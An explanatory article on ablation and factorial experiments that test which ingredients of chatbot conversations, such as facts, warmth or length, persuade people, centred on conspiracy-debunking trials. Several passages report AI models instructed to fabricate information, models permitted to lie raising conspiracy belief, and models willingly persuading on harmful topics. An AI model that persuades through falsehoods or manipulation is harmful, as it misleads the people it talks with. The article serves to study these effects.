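# Factorial and ablation experiments on how AI persuades people

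## Why does a chatbot-versus-control trial not show how AI persuades?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change people's opinions in conversation. Researchers measure this effect with randomized trials in which one group talks with a chatbot that argues for a position and a comparison group does something else. Both groups report their opinions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, list such effects on belief in conspiracy theories, support for presidential candidates, and scepticism about climate change and vaccines. Many parts of a conversation might persuade people, including facts, a friendly tone and answers to their own objections. Comparing a chatbot with a control group cannot tell the effects of these parts apart, so other experiments vary them separately.

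### The 2024 conspiracy trial

Much of this research starts from one trial. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, September 2024) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could talk people out of a conspiracy theory they already believed. Many psychologists held that facts could do little to change such beliefs, because conspiracy theories satisfy needs such as the wish for certainty or control. The three researchers suspected instead that earlier corrections had been too shallow and general to answer the particular evidence each believer had in mind.

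American adults, taking part online, first described in their own words a conspiracy theory they found credible, then the evidence or events that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each answer in one sentence. Participants then rated their confidence in that statement from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The analysis included only people who had named an actual conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or above.

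Next, the survey software assigned about 60% of participants to discuss their theory with an AI and about 40% to chat with the same AI about an unrelated topic, as a control. Each version of an experiment is called an arm, and the one whose effect researchers want to measure is the treatment. Both conversations ran for three rounds, and those about conspiracy theories took 8.4 minutes on average. Afterwards, everyone rated the same one-sentence statement again.

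The two arms differed in the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation and the participant does not see. In the treatment arm, the prompt instructed the model to "very effectively persuade users to stop believing in the conspiracy theory" and included the theory and the participant's rating. The participant's written reasons were the opening message. The control prompts instructed the model to chat about the American medical system or firefighters, or to debate whether cats or dogs are better.

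Belief in the treatment arm fell by about 20% of its starting level, which was above 80 on the scale. In the article's original analysis, treated participants ended 16.8 points below the control group in the first study and 12.3 points below in the second. Participants in the first study rated their theory again ten days and two months later, and the effect had not measurably shrunk.

In June 2026, *Science* attached a warning to the article. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. They told the journal that a corrected analysis gave results of the same direction and substantive size. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quoted the political scientist Brendan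 Nyhan, who said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released the corrected files in September 2026 in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). The main analyses now use 2,044 believers with complete ratings, instead of the 2,190 reported in the article, and still show a fall of about 20%. The two point estimates above predate the correction, so they are best read as approximate.

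### What random assignment establishes

Without a control group, a fall in belief ratings after the persuasive conversation would have been hard to interpret. People chosen for a study because they gave a high rating tend to give a somewhat lower one the next time, whatever happens in between (regression to the mean). Writing out the reasons for a belief might also weaken it. The control group was chosen in the same way and also wrote out its reasons, and in the original analysis its belief fell by only 1% in the first study and 3% in the second.

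Random assignment makes this comparison fair because it makes the two groups similar on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from how the groups were treated.

Let Y(1) be the rating a person would give after the treatment and Y(0) the rating the same person would give after the control conversation. The treatment effect for that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because each person has only one of the two conversations. But the average rating in the treatment group estimates the average of Y(1) for all participants, and the average rating in the control group estimates the average of Y(0). The difference between these two averages estimates the average treatment effect. The researchers also adjusted for each person's first rating, which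 makes the estimate more precise without changing what it estimates.

The measured effect is an average, which can hide a lot of variation between participants. In the first study's original analysis, 27.4% of treated participants finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Some believers changed sides, and many others moved a little or not at all.

### What differed between the two conversations

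An ingredient here is any feature of the persuasive conversation that an experimenter could in principle change while keeping the rest the same. The prompts and procedure that Costello and colleagues published show that their 2024 treatment changed many ingredients at once.

| Feature | Treatment conversation | Control conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The participant's own conspiracy theory | Medical system, firefighters, or cats versus dogs |
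| Position on the theory | The AI argued that it was unsupported | The prompts told the AI to avoid conspiracy theories |
| Facts and reasoning | Counterevidence, other explanations, calls to think critically | None about the theory |
| Use of the person's reasons | The AI had them from the start and answered them | The prompts did not include them |
| Purpose | To change a belief | To hear about experiences, or to debate pets |
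| Manner | An argument in simple language | Mostly open-ended questions, in simple language |
| Length | No limit; replies often ran to hundreds of words | No limit, and no attempt to match the treatment |
| Partner | Participants knew it was an AI | Participants knew it was an AI |

It is harder to tell whether the control conversations rule out politeness as an explanation. None of the prompts mentioned it, and GPT-4 Turbo may have been courteous in every arm. But courtesy could lower people's defences when their beliefs are under attack and have no such effect in a chat about firefighters, where there would be no defences to lower.

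Participants in both arms knew they were talking to an AI, so that knowledge cannot explain the gap by itself, but it may still contribute. If people defer to an AI because they think it is impartial, that deference can change a belief only when the AI takes a position on it, and the AI did so in only one arm. A feature that both arms share cancels out of the comparison only if it does not change how well the other features work.

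The trial cannot show how much each ingredient of the treatment contributed. Suppose the treatment had just two ingredients, facts and a friendly manner, and lowered belief by 12 points. Facts alone might account for all 12 points, friendliness alone might, or each might contribute 6. Or neither might have any effect alone, because people attend to facts only when a friendly partner offers them, while the two together lower belief by 12 points. The trial's result would be the same in all four cases.

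Let m(f, w) be the average final rating when facts are present (f = 1) or absent (f = 0) and the manner is warm (w = 1) or not (w = 0). The trial estimates only m(1,1) and m(0,0). The effect of facts is m(1,0) − m(0,0) in a cool conversation and m(1,1) − m(0,1) in a warm one. The trial cannot estimate either effect, because no participant had a conversation with only facts or only warmth. Recruiting more people would make the two estimates more precise but would not provide the other two averages. With eight ingredients, each present or absent, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible conversations, and a two-arm trial observes two of them. Ablation designs, which remove one ingredient, and factorial designs, which combine several in every possible way, estimate some of the missing averages.

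The choice of control determines which differences between the groups could explain a chatbot's effect. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. They compared AI fact-checking conversations with an unrelated dialogue and with a simple statement that the claim was wrong. The fact-checking conversations lowered belief more than either. Being told that the claim was wrong can't explain the advantage over the simple statement, because both groups were told this. But the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the evidence, the reasoning, the length and the exchange itself.

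### The inference from the result to the evidence

The 2024 article concluded that many believers will revise their views if given sufficiently compelling evidence, and it counted the result against theories that explain conspiracy belief mainly by psychological needs. Random assignment supports the claim that the conversation lowered belief, but it does not show that the evidence was the cause, because a believer won over by patience and attention would have given the same ratings.

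Costello and colleagues acknowledged that each conversation mixed rational argument with social cues, which made the underlying process unusually hard to confirm. They also had GPT-4 Turbo label the persuasion strategies in the transcripts, and it found heavy use of evidence-based alternative explanations in 83% of conversations. But a strategy can appear in nearly every conversation without contributing to persuasion, so these labels don't establish which strategies worked.

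Two years later, the same three researchers set out rival explanations in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). The effect might come from the content (the counterevidence persuades people), the source (people defer to an AI they take to be neutral) or the interaction (a long, personal, unthreatening exchange lowers resistance or wears down objections). They also raise a possible measurement problem. The one-sentence statement that participants rated often included the evidence they had cited, so someone who still believed in the plot might lower their rating only because they now thought that particular argument was wrong. The control group does not rule this out, because only treated participants heard their arguments rebutted.

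### Three meanings of "mechanism"

People who ask for the mechanism of AI persuasion may want any of three things, and the evidence that would satisfy them differs.

One possible explanation for a chatbot's persuasiveness is a feature of its messages, such as containing more facts. Testing this requires an experiment that changes the number of facts while keeping tone, length and everything else the same. The experimenter also has to inspect the resulting conversations, since a model told to leave out facts may replace them with something else.

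Some explanations of how AI persuades are psychological. The listener may have learned something new, come to trust the speaker, or run out of counterarguments. In research described in a news report by McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, the communication researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that a more conversational chatbot weakened users' belief that machines lack human intuition and judgement, and that users trusted it more even when its information was wrong. To establish such a process, researchers must measure it as well as the final belief. They also need evidence that the process changed the belief, which is hard to get because an experimenter can assign people to conversations but cannot directly set how much they trust the speaker.

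Engineers and regulators often care most about the effects of choices the builder controls, such as the system prompt, training method or model. Claims about these effects are the easiest to test. The researcher randomly assigns participants to versions of the system that differ only in one such choice, and the difference in outcomes is the effect of that choice, even if nobody understands how it came about.

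Answering "how" in one sense does not answer it in the others. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 3.8 points when the prompt ruled out evidence and reasoned argument, compared with 10.9 points under the standard prompt. This establishes the effect of one lever, the instruction. Costello and colleagues note that the instruction removed specific facts, source citations and precision together, so it is still somewhat unclear which feature of the message was responsible. The process in the listener is even less clear. A message dense with facts might persuade because people learn from it, or because it makes the speaker look like an expert they would be foolish to contradict.

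### Why the answer matters for safeguards

Whether a chatbot informs people or manipulates them depends partly on these distinctions, and the answer affects which safeguards are suitable. If a chatbot persuades through factual claims, regulating their accuracy is a natural safeguard. The experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues give this idea some support. Models permitted to lie could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, and instructing them to give only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote the theories. Persuasion through factual claims can still be dishonest, because the claims can be false.

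If a chatbot's influence came mainly from warmth or a conversational manner, a rule requiring accuracy would not prevent much of it, because the chatbot could say nothing untrue and still gain more trust than its arguments deserved. Limits on simulated intimacy might then help more, as might tools that prompt users to check what they hear. Liao and Sundar found that verification tools made users more sceptical of a chatbot's claims.

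## How do ablation and factorial designs separate the ingredients?

To learn what one ingredient contributes, researchers randomly assign people to conversations with or without it. The estimate can depend heavily on what else the researchers include in those conversations. The four common designs are shown below, with facts and warmth as the ingredients.

| Design | Arms | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
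| Additive | Neither ingredient; facts only | Does a bare conversation persuade more once it has facts? |
| Ablation | Both ingredients; warmth only | How much does the full conversation lose without facts? |
| Strategy comparison | Facts only; warmth only; other single strategies | Which strategy persuades most by itself? |
| Factorial | Neither; facts only; warmth only; both | What does each ingredient do, and does that depend on the other? |

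Additive designs and ablations both measure a simple effect, the effect of one ingredient while the others are held fixed. The other ingredients are absent in an additive design and present in an ablation, so the two designs can give different results for the same ingredient.

Strategy comparisons are popular because a researcher can add an arm by writing a new instruction. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, gave the model one of eight instructions at random in each conversation, and the one that asked for facts and evidence did best. Such a comparison ranks instructions but doesn't quite measure ingredients, because a model told to tell stories may leave out facts to make room, and a model told only to be as persuasive as possible will use some facts anyway.

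### Removing one ingredient at a time

In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues mainly used ablations, changing one feature of the full debunking conversation in each arm. In one arm, they warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, so that it no longer seemed neutral. Belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 under the standard procedure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They infer from results like this that the missing feature was not necessary for a large effect.

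The inference is sound but limited, because the experiment could not reliably detect moderate losses in persuasion. For the warning, the 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true difference with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model) runs from 6.1 points less persuasion to 2.5 points more. Each comparison had an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result (80% power) only if the true difference was about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the whole effect. The researchers also note that they never changed these features in combination. If two features can substitute for each other, removing only one will change little.

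Another ablation removed the AI's advantages in length and speed together. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with elite competitive debaters. In the first experiment, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. In the second, one arm shortened and slowed the AI's replies to match the debaters', at about 51 words and 92 seconds each. This reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, enough to erase its lead over debaters who had practised against it. Separating the effects of length and speed would take two more arms, one with short, fast replies and one with long, slow ones.

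Psychotherapy researchers met these problems earlier. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (Watkins and Newbold, 2020) discusses a well-known trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. One group of patients received only behavioural activation, which helps people return to rewarding activities. A second group also worked on their negative thoughts, and a third worked on deeper beliefs as well. The trial found no significant difference between the three groups, and some observers concluded that activation alone was enough. But because every patient received activation, the trial could not estimate its effect or show whether work on negative thoughts helps patients who get no activation. The trial also had only 50 patients per group, and Watkins and Newbold cite an estimate that detecting the smallest clinically important difference takes 274 per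 group.

### Main effects and the interaction

A factorial design runs the missing combinations. With two ingredients, each present or absent, it has four arms, and researchers call it a 2×2 design. Let m(f, w), earlier the average final rating, now stand for the average shift towards the AI's position, in points. As before, 1 means that an ingredient is present and 0 that it is absent. Three quantities summarize the four averages:

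- Main effect of facts = ½ × {[m(1,0) − m(0,0)] + [m(1,1) − m(0,1)]}
- Main effect of warmth = ½ × {[m(0,1) − m(0,0)] + [m(1,1) − m(1,0)]}
- Interaction = [m(1,1) − m(0,1)] − [m(1,0) − m(0,0)]

The main effect of facts is the average of two simple effects, one in cool conversations and one in warm ones. The interaction is the simple effect in warm conversations minus the one in cool conversations. It is positive when facts add more persuasion in warm conversations, negative when they add less, and zero when they add the same amount in both.

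Papers scale the interaction differently, so a reader comparing two of them has to check which convention each one follows. *Reconciling design-based and model-based causal inferences for split-plot experiments* (2021) uses the full difference, as here. Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, halve it, so every effect is the average of half the arms minus the average of the other half.

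### When two ingredients can replace each other

The following numbers are invented. They give the average shift, in percentage points, in each of the four arms.

| | No warmth | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| **No facts** | 2 | 8 |
| **Facts** | 8 | 9 |

An ablation starts from the full conversation, which shifts opinion by 9 points. Removing facts leaves 8 points, and so does removing warmth, but removing both leaves only 2. A researcher who ran only the first three arms would see a loss of 1 point from each removal and might wrongly conclude that both ingredients are unimportant.

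An additive study starts from the bare conversation. Adding facts alone gains 6 points, and so does adding warmth alone. Adding both gains only 7 points, less than the 12-point sum of the separate gains.

The factorial design recovers the whole pattern. The main effect of facts is ½ × (6 + 1) = 3.5 points, and the main effect of warmth is also 3.5. The interaction is 1 − 6 = −5 points, which is negative and large enough to show that the ingredients are largely redundant. Once a conversation has one of them, the other adds little persuasion.

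Some ingredients may also work only in combination. If facts and warmth shift opinion by 12 points together but have no effect separately, removing either one eliminates the whole effect, and the two losses add up to 24 points, twice the actual effect. The losses in a set of ablations are therefore not shares of a total. Even if removing facts eliminates two-thirds of an effect, removing the other ingredients might eliminate all of it, because facts might do nothing without them.

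Analysts usually estimate a 2×2 with a regression that contains a term for each ingredient and a term for their product. Whether an ingredient's coefficient is a simple effect or a main effect depends on how they code absence and presence. If they code absence as 0 and presence as 1, the coefficient for facts in the invented example is 6, the simple effect of facts when warmth is absent. If they code absence as −½ and presence as +½, the coefficient is 3.5, the main effect. The interaction is −5 either way. Papers sometimes report the simple effect as the main effect.

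### How many people each estimate needs

Suppose N people are spread evenly over the four arms, and their outcomes vary within each arm with standard deviation σ. A main effect compares one half of the sample with the other half. The average of each half has variance σ²/(N/2), so the difference between them has variance 4σ²/N. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is the square root of this:

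Standard error of a main effect = 2σ/√N

The interaction combines four averages, each from only a quarter of the sample. Each has variance σ²/(N/4), and the four add up to 16σ²/N:

Standard error of the interaction = 4σ/√N

A study has 80% power at the usual 5% significance level when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors from zero. With σ = 20 points and N = 4,000, the standard error is 0.63 points for a main effect and 1.26 points for the interaction, so the smallest effects the study can detect with that power are about 1.8 and 3.5 points. Researchers can detect smaller effects by adjusting for each person's opinion before the conversation, since σ then covers only the variation that this earlier opinion does not predict.

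Every participant in a 2×2 design contributes to both main effects. Of 4,000 people, 2,000 receive facts and 2,000 do not, and the same 4,000 are also split evenly between warmth and no warmth. Two separate two-arm trials would need 8,000 people for the same precision.

Detecting an interaction takes a much larger sample than detecting a main effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman calculated how much larger in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), assuming that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. Its standard error is also twice as large, so its ratio of effect to error is a quarter of the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so raising that ratio fourfold takes 4² = 16 times as many people. The study of 4,000 that can just detect a main effect of 1.8 points would need 64,000 people to detect an interaction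 of 0.9 points.

A test for that interaction in the original sample of 4,000 has only 10% power. Estimates that do reach significance will exaggerate the interaction, averaging more than three times its true value in Gelman's simulation.

The factor of 16 applies when the interaction is half the size of the main effect. In a follow-up with the same title (2023), Gelman shows that the required sample size falls as the interaction grows. If a treatment shifts one group by 25 points and another by 15, the main effect is 20 and the interaction is 10, so estimating the interaction takes 16 times the sample. If the shifts are 30 and 10, the interaction equals the main effect and takes four times the sample. If they are 40 and 0, the interaction is twice the main effect and takes the same sample size as the main effect.

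A factorial design can therefore detect strong redundancy with a fairly small sample. With σ = 20, a 2×2 with about 2,000 people would have 80% power to detect the interaction of −5 in the invented example. An ablation would need more than 6,000 people in each of its two arms to detect the 1-point loss with the same power, and it still would not show that the loss was small because the other ingredient made up for the missing one.

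### Running only some of the combinations

The number of arms in a full factorial design doubles with each added ingredient. A fractional factorial design runs only a carefully chosen subset of them. Watkins and Newbold illustrate this with IMPROVE-2, a trial of internet-delivered therapy for 767 adults with depression. Its seven therapy components could be combined in 128 ways, but the trial ran only 32 of them. Each component was present in half of the 32, so the researchers could still estimate every main effect from the whole sample.

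The price is that some effects become impossible to tell apart, a problem that statisticians call aliasing. A small case shows how it arises. Add a third ingredient, stories, to the invented example, and suppose that stories have no effect at all. A full design would have eight arms. A researcher runs these four:

| Facts | Warmth | Stories | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 2 |
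| Yes | No | No | 8 |
| No | Yes | No | 8 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |

The arms with stories average 5.5 points and the arms without them average 8, so stories seem to reduce persuasion by 2.5 points, although they have no effect. The apparent effect is half of the interaction between facts and warmth, because stories appear in exactly the arms where facts and warmth are both present or both absent. Adding more participants to these four arms would not correct the mistake.

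With a larger fraction of the combinations, the effects of interest can be confused only with effects that are less likely to matter. In IMPROVE-2, the main effects overlap only with interactions among three or more components. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features*, on the feedback that health workers receive about their performance, tested 32 of 64 combinations. Its main effects overlap with five-way interactions, and its two-way interactions overlap with four-way ones. The researchers assumed that these four-way and five-way interactions were negligible. The protocol *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST)*, for a trial of HIV care, similarly justifies testing 16 of 32 combinations on the grounds that the theory behind the trial predicted no sizeable interactions among three or four components.

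A fractional factorial design that mixes main effects with two-way interactions would be risky for studying AI persuasion. Facts, warmth and personal attention might plausibly replace or strengthen one another, and in such a design those interactions would look like main effects.

### A 2×2 of training methods

In the second experiment of *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues used a full 2×2 design to test two ways of making a model more persuasive. One was fine-tuning, or further training, on conversations that had already proved persuasive. The other was a reward model, a second AI model that predicts how persuasive each possible reply would be and picks the best. The researchers tested all four combinations (neither, fine-tuning only, reward model only, both) on a small and a large version of Llama, Meta's openly available language model. UK adults rated their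 agreement with policy statements before and after discussing political issues with the models.

The reward model increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points (p < .001). Hackenburg and colleagues put the baseline at 7.3 points in a later version of the article. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which was not significant (p = .230). The interaction between the two was not significant either (p = .558), so there was no sign that fine-tuning made the reward model more or less useful.

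If the four versions had similar numbers of participants, the experiment would probably have detected an interaction of about 1.2 points, about half the reward model's effect, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. An effect of 0.26 points with a p-value of .230 implies a standard error of about 0.22. With similar group sizes, the standard error of the interaction was therefore about 0.43, which gives 80% power to detect an interaction of about 1.2 points.

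The reward model had a much smaller effect on commercial models from OpenAI and xAI, averaging 0.63 points. Researchers could not fine-tune most of those models, so the 2×2 design did not include them. A main effect is an average over the settings in the experiment, including the choice of model, so it can change with the models tested.

### When the model does not follow the instruction

Random assignment does not ensure that a model follows its instructions. In the same experiment, when Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the large Llama model to use fabricated information, the share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher than with the ordinary instruction to use facts. Persuasion did not change significantly, but such a small difference in accuracy makes the comparison a weak test of whether false claims persuade people.

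Models may also refuse. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics. On some of the worst topics, GPT-4o tried in most cases, while Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in around 30%. Qwen3-32b often replied without trying to persuade or explicitly refusing. A researcher who counted only explicit refusals would miss these replies.

In these cases, the experiment estimates the effect of giving the instruction. Suppose a strategy adds 4 points when the model uses it, but the model does so in only three-quarters of conversations and otherwise behaves as it would have without the instruction. The arms will differ by 3 points on average. A manipulation check, which measures whether the instruction changed the conversation as intended, would reveal the problem.

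Discarding the conversations in which the model did not follow the instruction can bias the comparison. The model may refuse more often with hostile participants or on sensitive topics, and the comparison arm would still include such people and topics. Dividing the 3 points by three-quarters gives the right answer of 4 only if the instruction had no effect in the conversations where the model failed to follow it.

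### When people leave one arm more than another

Dropout can undo the balance created by random assignment. People annoyed by a persuasive conversation may quit before giving a final rating, which would make the conversation look more effective than it was. The problem is most serious when arms lose people at different rates. In the first experiment of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), 32 people dropped out of the debunking conversation, three dropped out of the irrelevant conversation, and nobody dropped out of the arm given a list of information.

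Dropout was similarly uneven in the second experiment of *Just the Facts*. Costello and colleagues lost 5.1% of participants from the full dialogue, 0.8% from the group that read a single message and 2.4% from the control conversation. They repeated the analysis using the first rating of anyone whose final rating was missing, which assumes that people who left hadn't changed their minds. The dialogue's estimated effect against the control fell from 13.1 to 12.5 points, while the single message's effect stayed at 10.3. The gap between dialogue and message therefore narrowed from 2.8 to 2.2 points, a loss of about a fifth, which shows that dropout can matter more for a small difference between ingredients than for a large overall effect.

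Carrying the first rating forward is the simplest form of imputation, which means filling in missing outcomes. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in 2025, after losing between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants in different parts of their study, and their main results held. The method underestimates persuasion if the people who left would have moved a little towards the AI's position, and overestimates it if the conversation drove them the other way. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) reviews more elaborate forms of imputation and warns that they can also fail when dropout depends on the missing outcomes.

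Analysts can bound the effect without guessing the missing values. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) explains the best-known method, by the economist David Lee. It assumes that anyone who would finish the arm with more dropout would also finish the arm with less. The arm with less dropout therefore includes some extra people who would have left the other arm. The analyst can't identify them, but can calculate how many there are from the difference in completion rates. Removing that many people with the highest outcomes from this arm gives one bound, and removing the same number with the lowest outcomes instead gives the other. The true effect for people who would finish either arm lies between the two, apart from chance error.

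In the *Just the Facts* comparison, the single-message arm kept 364 people, whose final belief averaged about 69. The method would remove about 16 of them. This would lower the average by about 1.4 points if all 16 had given a rating of 100, and raise it by about 3 if all had given 0. The gap of 2.8 points in favour of the dialogue would then be between 1.4 and 5.9 points. Under Lee's assumption, dropout alone could not reverse the direction of the gap, although chance error remains. The assumption could fail, because someone might quit a one-way message out of boredom but stay to argue in a dialogue.

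### Many comparisons and changing models

An experiment with eight strategies allows 28 pairwise comparisons. If the strategies were all equally persuasive, a 5% significance level would still produce 1.4 false positives on average. The strategy with the best result will also tend to look more persuasive than it is, because good luck helps a strategy come first.

*AI out-persuades expert humans* reports 318 estimates for individual human persuaders, of which three were above the AI's at the 5% level. About 16 would have been if every persuader had equalled the AI, so the three are no evidence that any human was better. The researchers also tested whether 14 characteristics of the audience changed the AI's lead. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false findings to about 5% of those declared significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares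 each with a threshold that rises with its rank (with 14 tests, 0.05/14 for the smallest, 2 × 0.05/14 for the next, and so on). Two characteristics passed, people's initial attitude and their knowledge of the issue.

Finally, the AI itself may change during a study. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o and found the later one 3.5 points more persuasive, a bigger difference than the reward model made for Llama. If a company updated its model halfway through an experiment, and most of one arm's participants took part after the update, that arm's ingredient could wrongly appear powerful. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the model version and running all arms over the same period.

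The same caution applies to comparisons between experiments. Costello and colleagues used GPT-4 in the first experiment of *Just the Facts* and GPT-5.2 in the second. The full conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points in the first and 14.6 in the second. But the second experiment also balanced Democrats and Republicans and used a different prompt to summarize people's beliefs, so the newer model is only one possible reason for the larger effect.

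## What happens when the AI may not use facts, or may not use false ones?

The first experiment of *Just the Facts* tested seven separate changes to a debunking conversation. Only instructing the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument clearly weakened the conversation's effect. Experiments on elections have also kept the AI from using facts, with less consistent results. Other experiments let the AI make factual claims but varied whether those claims had to be true.

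### Eight versions of one conversation

Costello and colleagues analysed 1,290 American adults who had described a conspiracy theory and rated their belief in it at 50 or higher, with an average of about 82. As in the 2024 trial, participants chatted with the AI, here GPT-4, for three rounds and then rated the same statement again. The table shows the average fall in belief with its 95% confidence interval. The last column compares each variant with the full conversation, with a 95% credible interval. A positive number means the variant persuaded more.

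| Arm | What changed | People | Fall in belief | Difference from full conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | Nothing | 333 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) | – |
| Inform only | The prompt asked for accurate information, not persuasion | 127 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Concise | The prompt asked for the shortest replies that would still persuade | 137 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
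| Warning | Participants learned that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Debate | The instructions presented the chat as a debate | 131 | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| General statement | The rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 164 | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| Early rating | Participants rated their belief before describing their evidence | 137 | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
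| No facts | The prompt ruled out evidence and reasoned argument | 129 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

The general-statement and early-rating arms kept the AI's instructions the same and tested how belief was measured. In the general-statement arm, people rated a statement that left out their particular evidence. If they had conceded only that this evidence was wrong, their ratings should have fallen less than ratings of a statement that included it, but the estimated fall was slightly larger. In the early-rating arm, people gave their first rating before describing their evidence, because describing it might have distorted that rating. Their ratings started at a similar level and changed by a similar amount.

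In the inform-only arm, GPT-4 had instructions to give the key evidence and explain why each claim was true or false. It did much less to build rapport than in the full conversation, yet belief fell by about as much. In the concise arm, the AI wrote an average of 588 words per conversation, compared with 1,226 in the full version. It made about 18 factual claims instead of about 26, so the shorter replies contained more factual claims per word.

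Each of these comparisons could miss a moderate loss of effect. On average, the six variants that kept facts and reasoning lowered belief by 0.6 points more than the full conversation (interval: 2.1 points less to 3.3 points more). This average is more precise than the individual comparisons, but a loss in one variant could be offset by a gain in another.

### What the no-facts instruction changed

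The no-facts prompt ruled out reasoning as well as facts. It told GPT-4 not to use "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations, and/or reason-based persuasion strategies", and to make clear that it believed the theory was false. The standard prompt asked the model to persuade users "based on their reasoning", but the published no-facts prompt omits that phrase. The chat still opened with the participant's written reasons, but the model had no instruction to answer them.

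GPT-4 mostly followed the instruction to avoid facts. Specific, checkable claims about events, documents or physical evidence fell from 12.5 per conversation to 0.7, and the share of first messages that cited credible sources fell from 80% to 2%. The model told more stories and drew more analogies, and 91% of its first messages encouraged empathy, compared with 54% in the full-conversation condition. One participant thought the US government had orchestrated the 9/11 attacks. The model wrote about the grief of the victims' families and suggested that letting go of unsupported claims would honour them, but the participant's belief rating stayed at 60. Another participant believed that the moon landing was faked. The model compared that theory to a thrilling book or film, and the participant's rating fell from 83 to 39.

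The model still used some reasoning. It told a participant who believed that an ancient group secretly controls society that even a few friends struggle to keep a secret, so a worldwide group could hardly keep one for centuries. This is a standard argument against large conspiracies, and the participant's rating fell from 75 to 50. A model that followed the prompt perfectly might have persuaded people even less.

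The no-facts arm tests several rival explanations together. Participants still had three rounds of conversation with an AI that told them plainly the theory was false. Another model rated the transcripts as showing about as much rapport as the full conversations. The no-facts conversations lowered belief by only 3.8 points, so a friendly exchange and the AI's word alone probably do not account for most of the full effect. Shorter replies do not explain the smaller effect either, because the no-facts conversations averaged 829 words, more than the concise ones, which lowered belief by 13.8 points.

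But it is unclear how much of the loss came from the missing facts, because sources, logical argument, alternative explanations and direct answers to the participant's own points disappeared along with them. When participants explained their final rating, 24% of those in the no-facts arm complained that the AI had gone off topic or stayed superficial, compared with 4% in the other arms.

The added stories about grieving families make the 7-point difference harder still to interpret. They may have annoyed people, which would explain some of the loss, or persuaded them, in which case facts and reasoning contributed more than the difference suggests. Separating these possibilities would take at least one arm that allows logical argument but no facts, and another in which the AI disagrees without arguing or telling stories. Costello and colleagues also used a mediation analysis to divide up the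 loss, but that requires stronger assumptions than comparing randomized arms.

### Did any effect remain without facts?

In the first version of the preprint, which reported 1,297 participants, Costello and colleagues described the no-facts conversation as having a "null effect". A later version gives the fall of 3.8 points, and its interval excludes zero. This experiment had no control conversation, so some of that fall might have happened anyway. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic.

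Subtracting those 1.4 points leaves an effect of about 2.4 points, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.4 to 5.2. The comparison is rough because the two experiments recruited people separately and used different models. The full conversation's effect is 9.5 points after the same subtraction, so the interval includes both zero and values above half of that effect.

With 129 people, the arm was too small to rule out a modest effect. The standard error of its average fall was about 1.25 points, so it had 80% power to detect only true falls of about 3.5 points or more. It would have missed a true fall of 2 points nearly two-thirds of the time.

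The evidence that removing facts and reasoning weakened the conversation is much firmer. Belief fell by 7.2 points less without them, and the low end of the interval for that difference is 2.8 points. The difference was larger among the 906 participants whose theory an AI fact-checker labelled false or mostly false. Their belief fell by 13.4 points after the full conversation and by 2.9 points after the one without facts.

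### Election candidates in Canada and Poland

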